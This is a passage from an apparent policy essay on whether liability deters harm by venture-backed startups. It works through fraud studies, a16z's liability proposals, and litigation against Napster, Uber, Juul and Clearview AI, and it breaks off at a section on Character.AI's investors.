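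*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, drawing on 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed startups founded since 2000. Among companies that had recently listed on the stock market, those with venture backing were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a class action within two years, after accounting for industry, size and earlier growth. That gap equals 54 percent of the average rate. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. A similar pattern appeared within single companies as control of the board changed, so differences between honest and dishonest founders don't fully explain it. Fraud was also more common where investors had stronger rights to be paid first, which leave a founder with little from a modest sale and a lot from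 a huge one.

These results support the theory's claims about weak oversight and payoffs that reward gambling, but they are weaker evidence on whether investors push founders into danger. If investors were the main source of misconduct, one would expect more fraud at startups whose boards they control, and there is less. Investors may instead have stopped supervising because they were competing for deals. Dyck and colleagues found that startups first funded in a boom were more likely to commit fraud later. ECGI's *Venture capital has a fraud problem*, a summary by the same researchers, attributes this to abundant money, which leads investors to accept founder-friendly terms and weaker monitoring. Broughman and Wansley reply that competing investors could pay more for their shares instead. Under their theory, that may not be enough, because a higher price leaves a nervous founder owning more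 of a risky company. The boom results are compatible with either explanation.

Fraud is also an imperfect proxy for danger to the public because its victims are often the investors, who have a strong reason to prevent it. The study did not measure whether investors who miss fraud against themselves look any harder for harm to strangers, though it is reasonable to suspect they do not. Fraud and public danger can overlap, as they did at the blood-testing company Theranos, whose false claims about its technology misled patients as well as investors.

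### Rewards for speed and harm that nobody sues over

In the $5 billion example, each tenth of a percentage point in the startup's chance of success is worth $5 million to its owners. Suppose the safety programme delays the launch and cuts that chance from 5 percent to 4.7 percent. The delay would cost the owners $15 million, and the programme itself would cost them another $5 million. Even if they had to pay for all the harm, they would skip the programme, because it would save them only $16 million in damages. If a rival could serve the same customers just as well, society would lose little from the delay and should still want the programme. So when companies are racing for the same market, making investors pay full damages would not be enough to correct the incentive.

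Some venture capitalists recommend this haste openly. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, advises startups that need to grow fast to release products that embarrass them and to "let fires burn", or put off problems that won't kill the company soon. PayPal, where he had been an executive, did this by absorbing the cost of credit-card fraud and postponing work on illegal transactions. But Hoffman accepts that some fields, such as synthetic biology, need tighter control of risks.

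Investors hurry their own decisions too. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, examines how venture firms check startups before investing. Each firm gains by moving quickly, relying on others' checks and keeping its founder-friendly reputation. The venture capitalist who trusted the big technology companies' lawyers on copyright was relying on others in much the same way. An AI agent's safety may go unexamined if every investor in a funding round assumes that somebody else has checked it.

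Deterrence weakens for any company when victims don't sue, but harm is more likely to stay hidden at private startups. They disclose far less than listed companies, and Dyck and colleagues treat going public as sharply raising the chance that past fraud will come out. Venture capitalists know more than outsiders, but by custom they almost never sue founders or criticize them in public, even when they examined a startup and decided not to fund it.

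Founders' later careers do not seem to suffer much either. Dyck and colleagues found that founders accused of fraud went on to start just as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had never been accused. An accident that injured outsiders might damage a founder's reputation more than a fraud case would, but nothing in these results suggests that investors would penalize the founder for it.

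### Do long-lived funds need a trusted market?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that its own interests favour safety. It says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products provoked a public backlash and the AI market collapsed.

This argument has some merit, and diversification strengthens it. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of the startup whose product can do $200 million of harm whether or not the business succeeds. The fund's share of the $5 million safety programme is $1 million, while its share of the savings in damages is only $160,000. But suppose the fund also has $1 billion in other AI companies, and an accident would frighten customers and reduce the value of those holdings by 2 percent, or $20 million. Reducing the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points then saves the fund another $1.6 million.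 The fund should now want the programme, although an owner with no other AI companies would not.

The programme is worthwhile to the fund only if an accident would reduce the value of its other AI companies by at least about 1 percent. A disaster at a famous developer could do that, but an accident at an obscure startup usually won't, and harm that never becomes public doesn't affect trust. The fund also loses value when startups it doesn't own cause a backlash, and it cannot make those startups safer. So a16z's argument works best for spectacular accidents and for investors with large holdings across the industry.

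The proposals from a16z would also reduce what its companies might have to pay. The firm says people who use AI to do harm must not escape liability, and it wants enforcement agencies to have enough staff and money. But it wants the law to presume that users, not developers, are responsible for what a system produces at their request. It suggests limits on damages and a statute of repose, which bars claims filed more than a fixed time after a product's release. It would have each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a court put 60 percent of the blame for a $10 million loss on a bankrupt startup and 40 percent on a frontier developer, the victim would collect $4 million. Under joint and several liability, which a16z opposes, the developer could have to pay the whole $10 million.

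The firm defends these limits as protection for what it calls "Little Tech", startups that cannot afford long trials or large judgments. Legal costs do burden small companies, even when they win, but a limit on damages is harder to justify this way. A startup with $5 million gains nothing from a $50 million limit because it couldn't pay that much anyway, so the limit mainly benefits richer companies and their shareholders.

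a16z also has a large political stake in the outcome. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies the number one threat to startups, and *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund. Johnston, who writes for the Midas Project, a critic of the firm, also surveyed 18 of its most notorious investments, including AI companion apps linked to suicide and a platform that hosted models for making sexual deepfakes. Because of how he chose them, they are weak evidence about the typical investment, but they suggest that a fund's long life has not kept a16z from backing products that damage trust in AI.

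a16z argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of controlling how companies develop it. Ramakrishnan (2026) disagrees about frontier AI, where society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks, and calls for regulation before harm occurs.

### Selling before the claim arrives

A fund that lasts twenty years can sell its stake in a company as soon as it finds a buyer. Pollman traces the habit of returning profits to investors on a set timeline to the 1960s. A successful startup often takes five to ten years from its first venture investment to an exit. A contested injury case commonly takes two to four years from the harm to a judgment, and an appeal can add another year or more. The fraud case over Frank, a startup that helped students apply for financial aid, moved at a similar pace. JPMorgan, which had bought the company, sued Frank's founders in December 2022,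 and a court sentenced one of them in September 2025.

Suppose a fund buys into a startup in 2026 and sells in 2034, and courts take three years to decide a claim. The fund will have sold its shares before courts rule on any harm done after 2031. Those last three years may well be the most dangerous, because the company then has the most users. Liability for harm that takes longer to recognize, such as the effect of a chatbot on a child's development, could fall almost entirely on later owners. A statute of repose could prevent victims from suing anybody over such harm.

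Selling before a lawsuit helps the fund only if the buyer doesn't lower the price to account for the risk. Broughman and Wansley make this point about startups that break antitrust law by selling below cost to drive out rivals. Investors in these startups can ignore a future lawsuit as long as they expect the buyers of their shares to ignore it too. A well-informed buyer would pay $20 million less for a company with a 10 percent chance of owing $200 million, but only $4 million less if the $5 million safety programme had cut the chance to 2 percent. The programme would therefore raise the sale price by $16 million, the same amount it saves society, so the seller would pay for it even though the lawsuit would come after the sale.

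The incentive disappears if buyers cannot tell which startups are careful. If half of them are, the average chance of harm is 6 percent, and buyers will take $12 million off the price of every company. A careful seller then receives the same price as a careless one, despite having spent $5 million on care. Startups will stop paying for care, every startup's chance of harm will rise to 10 percent, and buyers will take off $20 million. Each seller would be $11 million better off if it could buy the programme and prove that it had.

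Buyers have some protection. An acquirer can inspect a startup's records and often holds back part of the price for a year or so in case claims appear. A company that lists its shares must describe its main legal risks. These measures work much better for an existing lawsuit than for an undiscovered weakness in an AI agent. Buyers also misjudge risks that are easier to see. The venture firm Benchmark made hundreds of millions of dollars on the office-rental company WeWork, which had to abandon its stock-market listing. Investors in the chatbot company Character.AI cashed out through a 2024 deal with Google, before the first lawsuit over a user's death.

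Founders can sell early too, though usually only part of their stake. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of startups' early funding rounds included a sale of founders' shares. Such sales make founders more willing to take risks and leave the person who sets the safety budget with less to lose. Parker Conrad, the founder of Zenefits, sold $10 million of his shares in 2015. Months later it came out that he had created software to help employees skip training required by insurance regulators. Broughman and Wansley say it is unclear whether the board knew about the software when it approved the sale.

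## Did earlier waves of technology lawsuits change what startups did?

Lawsuits have closed several well-known startups, and a few suits cost investors more than they had invested. Evidence that lawsuits made startups' products safer is much harder to find.

Copyright owners have had the strongest weapon because American law lets them claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, without proving any loss. When the media company Viacom accused YouTube of infringing 160,000 works, YouTube and its parent, Google, could have owed $24 billion, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Google could afford to fight, but a small startup facing such a claim is more likely to fold.

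### Napster and its backers

Napster let more than 40 million people copy songs from each other's computers without paying. Record companies began suing it in 1999, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's rulings forced it to shut down in July 2001. It filed for bankruptcy the next year and was by then judgment-proof. The Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster’s Saga Back in Court* reports that Patel planned to ask the plaintiffs in nine remaining suits whether she could dismiss their cases, since there would be nothing left to recover.

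Universal, EMI and a group of songwriters then sued Napster's backers for billions of dollars. The venture firm Hummer Winblad had invested $13 million in 2000, and the German media company Bertelsmann had lent $85 million. The plaintiffs argued that both had effectively controlled Napster. Hank Barry, a Hummer Winblad partner, had been its chief executive for more than a year, and Bertelsmann could convert its loan into majority ownership. Venture experts told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a court had held investors liable in this way.

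No court did so here either, because the backers settled. But in 2004 Patel refused to dismiss the claims and left open how much control an investor needed to be liable, according to Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004). Two days after two Hummer Winblad partners received subpoenas, a third, Ann Winblad, told employees to delete certain emails. Patel called the firm's conduct gross negligence and said she would bar any defence that the missing emails might have contradicted, according to Pollstar's *Gigs & Bytes* (2006). The firm reached a tentative settlement with Universal and EMI in December 2006, according to Urda's *End In Sight For Hummer Winblad In Napster Saga* (2006).

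Bertelsmann paid Universal $60 million and agreed to pay EMI between $50 million and $150 million, according to people cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Napster lawsuits near resolution*. Those two settlements cost more than the $85 million it had lent Napster. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, cite an estimate that Napster's investors together paid a nine-figure sum, so their losses, unusually, were not limited to their stakes.

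Other investors reconsidered how closely to control the companies they backed. One commentator quoted by Lerner and Rafert wrote that firms investing in content distribution had to "review and rethink" their usual arrangements. This could be bad for safety. An investor worried about being sued for controlling a startup can invest less, insist that the startup obey the law, or give up its board seat and ask fewer questions. Giving up the seat is the easiest, and Dyck and colleagues found more fraud at startups where founders controlled the board.

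Napster had little chance to change. The court's order required it to block all infringing songs, and its best efforts were not enough. Another company, Roxio, bought the name and used it for a legal service. Many users moved to other free file-sharing programs, as Bertelsmann had predicted when it defended its loan to Napster.

### Veoh and Aereo

Universal sued investors again in its case against Veoh, a video-sharing site. It sued the company in September 2007 and added three investors, Shelter Capital, Spark Capital and the Tornante Company, in August 2008. The US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims against them less than six months later. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011 and, after a rehearing, again in March 2013.

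The law firm Keker attributes the different outcome partly to the number of investors. None of the three was Veoh's only funder or held a majority of its board seats, so none could control the company alone. The appeals judges also worried about extending liability to "tangentially involved parties", according to Managing IP's *Veoh vindicated again in Ninth Circuit ISP liability case*. Sharing a deal among several firms, which venture investors usually do mainly to spread risk, therefore also protected Veoh's investors from liability.

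vLex's *Killing Me Softly With A Song* recounts that Veoh also won its case, but had gone out of business by then. Its founder blamed the legal battles and the weak economy. The investors owed Universal nothing, but they lost their investment even though courts found that Veoh had followed the law, so the company's care made little difference to them.

The television startup Aereo designed its service to fit a court ruling. In 2008 a New York appeals court had allowed the cable company Cablevision to record programmes for customers on its own servers. Aereo therefore rented each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television from it over the internet. It also chose New York as its base because the ruling was binding there.

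The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in June 2014. The company suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy in November. Broadcasters had claimed about $99 million in damages and settled for $950,000, about 1% of that. Aereo's investors lost most of the nearly $100 million they had put in, but two of them, IAC and FirstMark, soon backed its founder's next company, the internet provider Starry. The threat of a lawsuit had influenced Aereo's engineering. The company had spent money on extra antennas to make its service look legal, but this didn't benefit the broadcasters.

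### Did copyright suits scare investors away?

Lerner and Rafert used the Cablevision ruling to measure how legal risk affects investment. Before the ruling, venture investors feared that record labels and film studios would sue any startup that stored customers' files. The ruling reduced that risk in the United States but not in Europe. It also seems to have been a surprise, since shares in 25 listed companies with cloud-computing businesses rose 1.2 to 1.4 percent more than expected over two days.

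Lerner and Rafert measured the share of information technology venture money that went to cloud companies between 2006 and 2010. After the ruling, the American share rose by 2.6 percentage points more than the European share. They estimated the extra American investment at between $728 million and $1.3 billion over two and a half years. The increase was clear among companies that rent out storage, which were most exposed to copyright suits, but statistically insignificant among companies that sell ready-made software. Internet companies in general had no such increase.

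This pattern makes it fairly likely that the ruling had some effect, but the dollar estimates are uncertain. Average investment in American cloud companies rose from $131 million a quarter before the ruling to $185 million afterwards. Over ten quarters, that is an increase of about $540 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of what the ruling added. The estimates therefore imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling, as it might have, because the financial crisis worsened sharply a month later. But the only evidence of what would have happened comes from Europe, where cloud companies were receiving $7 million to $9 million a quarter, so a couple of deals could change the comparison.

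The French results are weaker still. Lerner and Rafert report that a 2008 ruling against the online video recorder Wizzgo reduced investment in French cloud companies by about $16 million over two years. Those companies had received no venture money in the three years before the ruling and received a little afterwards, so investment fell only relative to the rest of the European Union.

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, asked 31 founders, executives and investors from technology companies, venture firms and record labels what had happened, and published the interviews in 2012. They described digital music after Napster as a "wasteland" for venture funding, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*. One founder remembered being threatened with the remark that it was too bad he had children who would want to go to college. In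 *Copyright and Innovation*, a later reply to his critics, Carrier recalls another interviewee calling the suit against Hummer Winblad a "cautionary tale" for anyone with a chequebook.

Several interviewees had tried to comply with the law. One said his service could block nearly all of the files the labels objected to, but the labels demanded that it block every one. Another had put compliance procedures in place and, after being sued, offered to pay whatever the labels wanted, but they refused and told the company to close. If these accounts are right, the suits gave startups a reason to leave digital music but little reason to behave better if they stayed. In the formula *x + p(x)H*, spending on care is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of having to pay, so a company that expects the same lawsuit whatever it does has no reason to spend the money.

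These accounts may be wrong or incomplete. Founders of failed companies have a reason to blame others, and many of Carrier's quotations are anonymous. Steven Marks, then general counsel of the record industry's trade association, makes this complaint in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*. He notes that venture capitalists predicted disaster if the Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but after it did, the share of venture money going to media and entertainment rose from 4.6 to 7.1 percent. That category is too broad to settle the matter, though, because it can grow while investors avoid the few music services that copyright owners are most likely to sue. Marks also counts more than $1 billion invested in music companies in 2011 and 2012, a decade after Napster closed, so any freeze had ended by then.

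### Patent demands

Some companies, which critics call patent trolls, make no products and earn their money by enforcing patents. They are hard to fight because they have little reputation to protect and sell nothing that a startup could countersue over. Most of their demands never reach a court. Innovatio, for example, sent about 8,000 letters but filed only 26 cases.

Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015), in *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity*, compared patent suits with venture investment across American court districts and 24 industries from 1995 to 2012. Investment rose with the number of litigated patents up to a point and then fell. They think some litigation reflects a healthy industry with inventions worth protecting, while high levels reflect opportunism. When they looked only at plaintiffs who had filed at least twenty suits,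 their proxy for patent trolls, investment fell as litigation rose, with no initial increase.

The turning point is somewhat doubtful. Kiebzak and colleagues' coefficients place it at roughly 260 to 380 litigated patents a year in one industry and district, depending on the controls, while the average was 2.4. Almost all of the data therefore lies on the rising side of the curve, and the researchers acknowledge that a small number of observations seem to drive the pattern in the raw figures. The result for frequent plaintiffs matters more, but lawsuits are not random, because patent owners choose whom to sue and when, and may pick an industry just as its boom is ending.

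A 2014 draft by Tucker estimated that frequent plaintiffs had reduced venture investment by about $22 billion over five years. IPWatchdog (2014), a patent-law site, criticized that figure as startling. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped pay for both this research and the study of cloud computing, and Greg Rafert co-wrote both. The results are therefore less independent of each other than they look, though that doesn't make them wrong.

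State laws provide a better test, because their timing depends less on any one startup's prospects. Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi (2019), in *Patent trolls and startup employment*, studied 32 states that adopted laws against abusive patent demands at different times. Employment at high-tech startups rose by 4.4 percent after the laws took effect, mostly at information-technology companies, which patent trolls often target. Better access to venture capital and loans was an important reason. An earlier version of the paper found that 14 percent more companies received venture funding, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Slay the Patent Trolls* (2017).

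Dayani (2023) found in *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* that the same laws also led larger companies to buy fewer small ones. One plausible explanation is that a small company facing patent demands may sell itself to an owner that can afford lawyers. If so, legal threats can also move a risky business to a richer defendant, the opposite of the shift to poorer defendants that Ringleb and Wiggins suspected in dangerous industries.

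None of these patent studies shows that lawsuits prevent harm. Suppose the company with the appointment-booking agent pays for testing and live monitoring and still makes $100,000 a year under a negligence rule. Patent demands then start costing it $150,000 a year. It will close, and no safeguard for the clinics' records would have stopped the demands. Closing eliminates the remaining 2 percent chance of an accident only by eliminating the product. Investors may therefore be right that liability drives money away, but we can't tell from that whether anyone is safer.

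### Uber's small bills

Injury suits are closer to AI safety because the defendants could have prevented some of the harm. They also involve startups that treated existing law as something they could change. Jordan Barry and Elizabeth Pollman named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). A regulatory entrepreneur builds a business that depends on changing the law. The company often starts operating before the law is settled, grows until a ban would be unpopular, and asks its customers to lobby on its behalf.

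Uber is the standard example. In October 2010 San Francisco and California officials ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Three years later California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies, with its own rules on insurance and background checks.

On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver in San Francisco struck and killed a six-year-old girl, Sofia Liu. The driver was waiting for a ride request, and Uber argued that its insurance did not apply because he had no passenger. Her family sued in January 2014. In March Uber extended its insurance to drivers who were waiting for requests, and California later made this coverage compulsory. Uber settled with the family in 2015 for an undisclosed sum. The lawsuit probably helped persuade Uber to extend its insurance, along with bad publicity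 and the prospect of new rules. The extension made future victims more likely to be paid, but it is less clear whether it made anyone drive more carefully.

A second case, against Uber, changed even less. The company charged passengers a "Safe Rides Fee" and advertised its background checks as the best in the industry. Customers sued, calling this misleading, and in 2016 Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million and rename the charge a booking fee. Investors had recently valued Uber at more than $60 billion, so the payment was about 0.05 percent of its value, and renaming the fee was the sensible response for its owners.

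Uber moved much faster in France. In June 2015 police detained two of its managers over UberPop, a service whose drivers had no professional licence, and Uber suspended the service within a week. The arrests may not fully explain the suspension, since taxi drivers had also been holding violent protests and French law had turned against UberPop. In San Francisco, by contrast, an official order had led the company to change its name.

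Uber's investors eventually intervened. In June 2017 several of them, led by the venture firm Benchmark, forced out the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, after months of scandal over sexual harassment, alleged theft of trade secrets and software used to evade inspectors. Benchmark then sued him, which venture firms very rarely do. By this time Uber was worth almost $70 billion and was the most valuable holding of many of its investors. As the arithmetic in the previous section predicts, they tolerated the risk while the company was growing and acted once they had a highly valuable investment to protect. When Uber listed its shares in 2019, the market valued it at more than $75 billion.

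### Bird and Juul

The scooter company Bird followed Uber's example with less success. In 2017 it put rental scooters on the streets of Santa Monica, California, without the city's permission. The city brought criminal charges, which Bird paid about $300,000 to resolve in early 2018. A few months later investors valued the company at $2 billion. That year Bird sponsored a California law that let adults ride scooters without helmets. It did replace its first scooters, ordinary consumer models, with sturdier ones, but the early scooters wore out quickly under constant use, so Bird would have wanted better ones even if nobody had sued.

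Bird went public in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2023, which halted the injury suits against it. Its lenders bought the business, and injured people had to look mainly to Bird's insurers, which paid into a settlement fund in return for protection from further claims. What victims could recover therefore depended on the insurance Bird had bought. Its $2 billion valuation didn't help them, because a valuation is not an asset that claimants can collect.

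The e-cigarette company Juul paid far more. Schools, parents, young users and state governments accused it of marketing nicotine to children. It settled with most of the states for more than $1 billion, and in December 2022 it settled thousands of private cases for a reported $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The plaintiffs had also sued directors, including the early investors Nicholas Pritzker and Riaz Valani. A judge had allowed racketeering claims against them to proceed, and the 2022 settlement resolved the claims against them too.

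A month before that settlement, Pritzker and Valani put new money into Juul to keep it out of bankruptcy. They may have wanted to end the claims against themselves, or to rescue what remained of their investment. Either way, the victims gained because these defendants had money and still cared whether the company survived.

The early owners had also sold a large part of Juul at a very high price. In December 2018 the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of it, more than four times what Juul's later settlements cost, and Juul passed most of the money on to its existing shareholders and employees. By the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250 million, and the next March it gave the stake up. Lawsuits caused only part of this loss, because regulators had restricted Juul's products and competitors had taken its customers. But Altria was a large, experienced buyer with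 every reason to understand the legal risks of nicotine, and it had failed to lower the price to account for them. Juul's early investors may mainly remember that somebody else paid for most of the liability.

Juul changed its conduct in late 2018, when it stopped supplying most flavoured pods to shops and closed its American Facebook and Instagram accounts. It made these changes during a confrontation with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and before the big settlements, so they are better evidence of the effect of regulation than of liability. The settlements later added restrictions on marketing to young people.

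### Damages, closure and personal risk

| Company | Money at stake, compared with the company's value | Order to stop | People behind the company | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Claims of billions, far above its assets | Yes | Backers sued, and paid | The service closed |
| Veoh | Large claim, but Veoh won | No | Investors sued, claims dismissed | The company failed during the case |
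| Aereo | $99m claimed, $950,000 paid | Yes | Investors lost only their stakes | The service closed |
| Uber | A very small share | Yes, ignored in California in 2010 | Two managers detained in France | Wider insurance, a renamed fee, UberPop suspended in France |
| Bird | Small fine in 2018, injury claims in bankruptcy | Temporary, in some cities | Investors lost only their stakes | Sturdier scooters, mainly for commercial reasons |
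| Juul | Small beside its 2018 value, larger than its 2022 value | Yes, from the FDA in 2022, soon suspended | Directors sued, some of them investors | Fewer flavours and less marketing, mostly before the settlements |

Damages seem to have mattered little while a company was worth much more than it might owe. A credible threat of closure mattered more. In the previous section, the owners of a startup with a 5 percent chance of being worth $5 billion skipped a $5 million safety programme because it would save them only $0.8 million in damages. If an accident would instead lead a court to close the company and wipe out its value, the programme would save them $20 million (5 percent of 8 percent of $5 billion) by cutting the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, so they would buy it.

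They would be right to do so if the harm can happen whether or not the startup succeeds. But if only a successful startup can cause the harm, the programme costs more than it is worth to society, and the threat of closure makes the owners waste money. Closure is a blunt penalty because its size depends on the company's value rather than the victim's loss. It also doesn't deter a startup that is about to fail anyway. Uber shows that an order deters only if the company expects officials to enforce it.

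The evidence on personal exposure is thinner and comes from the cases of Napster's backers, Juul's directors and Uber's managers in France, and from what Carrier's interviewees remembered. All of it suggests that people pay attention when their own money or freedom is at risk. Only the French case shows a company changing its behaviour quickly, and there are other explanations for that. The personal threats that frightened music founders seem to have driven both careful and careless founders out of the business.

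### Less investment or safer products?

Medical device records can help show whether liability improves products, because American regulators track both new devices and the injuries they cause. Studies of venture investment can't show this because they measure money. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. While a company was defending a large group of injury suits, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. These suits took about seven years on average. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

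The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies kept filing patents at their usual rate. More importantly, the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. Fewer of the reported problems involved death or injury, and more of the companies' patents concerned safety. Liability delayed products, but the companies seem to have learned from it.

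The legal process may cause some of the delay. A plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesigned product as proof that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning anything during a lawsuit. An AI company could receive the same advice about a safety update, and the delay would be a worse problem there because the company could otherwise fix its software in a day.

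For twenty years the FDA kept reports on about 100 categories of device in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo used this administrative quirk to show that public information about injuries also substantially affects whether people sue. Their finding supports the earlier point that startups escape liability when harm stays hidden.

However, these were large, established companies that had the money to survive seven years of litigation and expected to still be selling devices in the same category afterward. Veoh went out of business before its own case ended. The study is therefore a fair guide to how a frontier developer might respond to injury suits, but a poor one for a startup with eighteen months of cash.

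The best test of whether liability can go too far comes from medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt and could not pay injured patients, they sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers earned very little from selling materials to implant makers and faced enormous potential costs, so they left the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation fell sharply across implants that depended on such materials, compared with other medical technology. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. The lawsuits hurt the makers of other implants, and presumably patients who could have used those implants.

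Innovation is an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous too, though it is unlikely that all of them were. Suppliers withdrew because their sales to implant makers were too small to justify working out which implants were good and which were bad. Congress evidently thought the effect harmful, because in 1998 it passed a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most of these suits.

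An AI startup that builds on a frontier developer's model could put the developer in DuPont's position. Suppose the developer earns $50,000 a year from a startup whose agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss that the startup cannot pay. If courts make the developer pay instead, its expected cost is $200,000 a year, so it will stop serving the startup unless it can charge at least $150,000 more. A careful startup with a valuable product could afford that. But a developer that cannot tell this startup from a careless one, whose agent has a 10 percent chance of an accident, may refuse to serve either.

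Frontier developers have more reason to stay in a market than DuPont did, because selling access to models is a large part of their business. They can also watch how customers use a model and restrict dangerous uses, whereas a polymer supplier has little control over a jaw implant after selling the material. They would probably withdraw only from uses where the possible damage is large and the revenue small. Society would welcome their withdrawal from some of these uses, such as agents that probe other people's computer systems. Their withdrawal from others, such as tools for rare diseases, would be a loss like the one that followed the DuPont suits.

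## What have AI lawsuits cost the companies and their backers so far?

AI companies have paid for lawsuits in very different ways, depending mainly on how much money they had when they were sued. Clearview AI, which sells face searches, could not pay in cash, so it offered the claimants a share of its future value. Character.AI's venture investors sold their stakes at a large profit before the first family sued over a death. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of the value investors placed on the company.

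### Clearview AI offers a share of itself

Clearview built a search engine for faces from photographs it copied from public websites. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links that often reveal a name. People began suing after the New York Times described the business in January 2020. Their strongest claims relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets a person claim $1,000 if a company broke the law through carelessness and $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. If one million Illinois residents had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion.

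Clearview had far less than that. *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois first approved a settlement, describes a startup that relied on investors' money and government contracts, which had dried up during the litigation. Talks failed in 2022 because the claimants wanted a large cash payment. The mediator, a retired judge, said Clearview could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". In a bankruptcy, several secured creditors would have collected before the claimants.

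When the two sides tried again in 2023, they agreed that the claimants would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in the company. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, so the stake was worth about $51.75 million. The claimants would get their money if Clearview listed its shares or sold itself. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell their claim or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The lawyers would take 39.1 percent, leaving about $31.5 million for an expected 65,000 to 125,000 claimants, or an average of roughly $250 to $480 each.

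The district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but an appeals court cancelled the approval in July 2026. Judge Hamilton, writing in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), objected to how the two sides had divided the money. Claimants from Illinois would have received ten shares of the fund each, those from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody at the negotiations had represented only that last group. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in equity, so a startup could still offer it if it gave each group of claimants its own lawyer, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) advise companies to do in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*.

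Victims usually cannot collect damages from a startup's valuation, but equity would give Clearview's claimants a share of whatever the company became. Equity also makes the threat to the owners larger. In the earlier example, where a startup had a 5 percent chance of being worth $5 billion, the $5 million safety programme saved the owners $0.8 million if the penalty for an accident was damages and $20 million if it was closure. If the penalty were instead 23 percent of the company, the programme would save them $4.6 million, almost as much as it cost.

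The owners still lose less in the settlement than in a bankruptcy. A $1 billion judgment would have wiped out the whole $225 million, while the settlement would have left Clearview's owners with about $173 million. The claimants' lawyers accepted this because a bankrupt Clearview might have paid their clients nothing. They also had reason not to ask for much more than 23 percent, since a larger share might have scared off the new investors Clearview needed to survive. The penalty therefore depended on what the company could bear, and very little on the harm it had done.

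Some people on the claimants' side did not want to keep Clearview in business. None of the eight people who originally represented the class agreed to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four who did. According to the lead lawyers, attorneys for the original eight had variously suggested seeking only a court order, suing until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing the companies that had used its searches. One of those companies, the department store Macy's, was already a defendant and had far more money than Clearview.

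Two claimants who appealed thought it wrong that victims would receive more if the business they were suing over grew. Victims would also depend on a single risky stake, whereas a venture fund has other holdings to fall back on.

Hamilton lists settlements by richer companies under the same Illinois law, including $650 million from Facebook and $92 million from TikTok. Facebook's payment was more than twelve times the estimated value of the Clearview stake, but less than 0.1 percent of Facebook's market value. Clearview therefore paid its victims much less, but its owners would have given up a far larger share of their company.

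### Did Clearview change?

Clearview changed its business considerably, mostly because of a lawsuit the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in May 2020, which sought a court order but no damages. Under a settlement two years later, Clearview may not open its database to private parties unless it complies with the Illinois law, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. Since the settlement, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

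After the claimants seeking damages asked for an injunction in 2021, Clearview agreed to stop passing on the face data of Illinois residents. The later 23 percent settlement added no limits on the business. Clearview also kept collecting faces despite the possibility of huge damages, and its database grew from three billion images in early 2020 to about ten billion in October 2021, while the lawsuits were under way.

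A court order can change a judgment-proof company when damages cannot, because obeying an order doesn't require much money, but the company has to want to stay in business. Legislation had a similar effect on Clearview. When California and Virginia passed privacy laws, the company either let people there opt out or stopped doing business in the state.

Even so, nobody made Clearview give up face searches. They were its whole business, and Hamilton thought the company unlikely to surrender them in a settlement. Facebook, which could lose one feature and remain one of the most valuable companies in the world, shut down its face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its settlement. It cited public concern and unclear rules.

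### Character.AI's investors leave before the lawsuits

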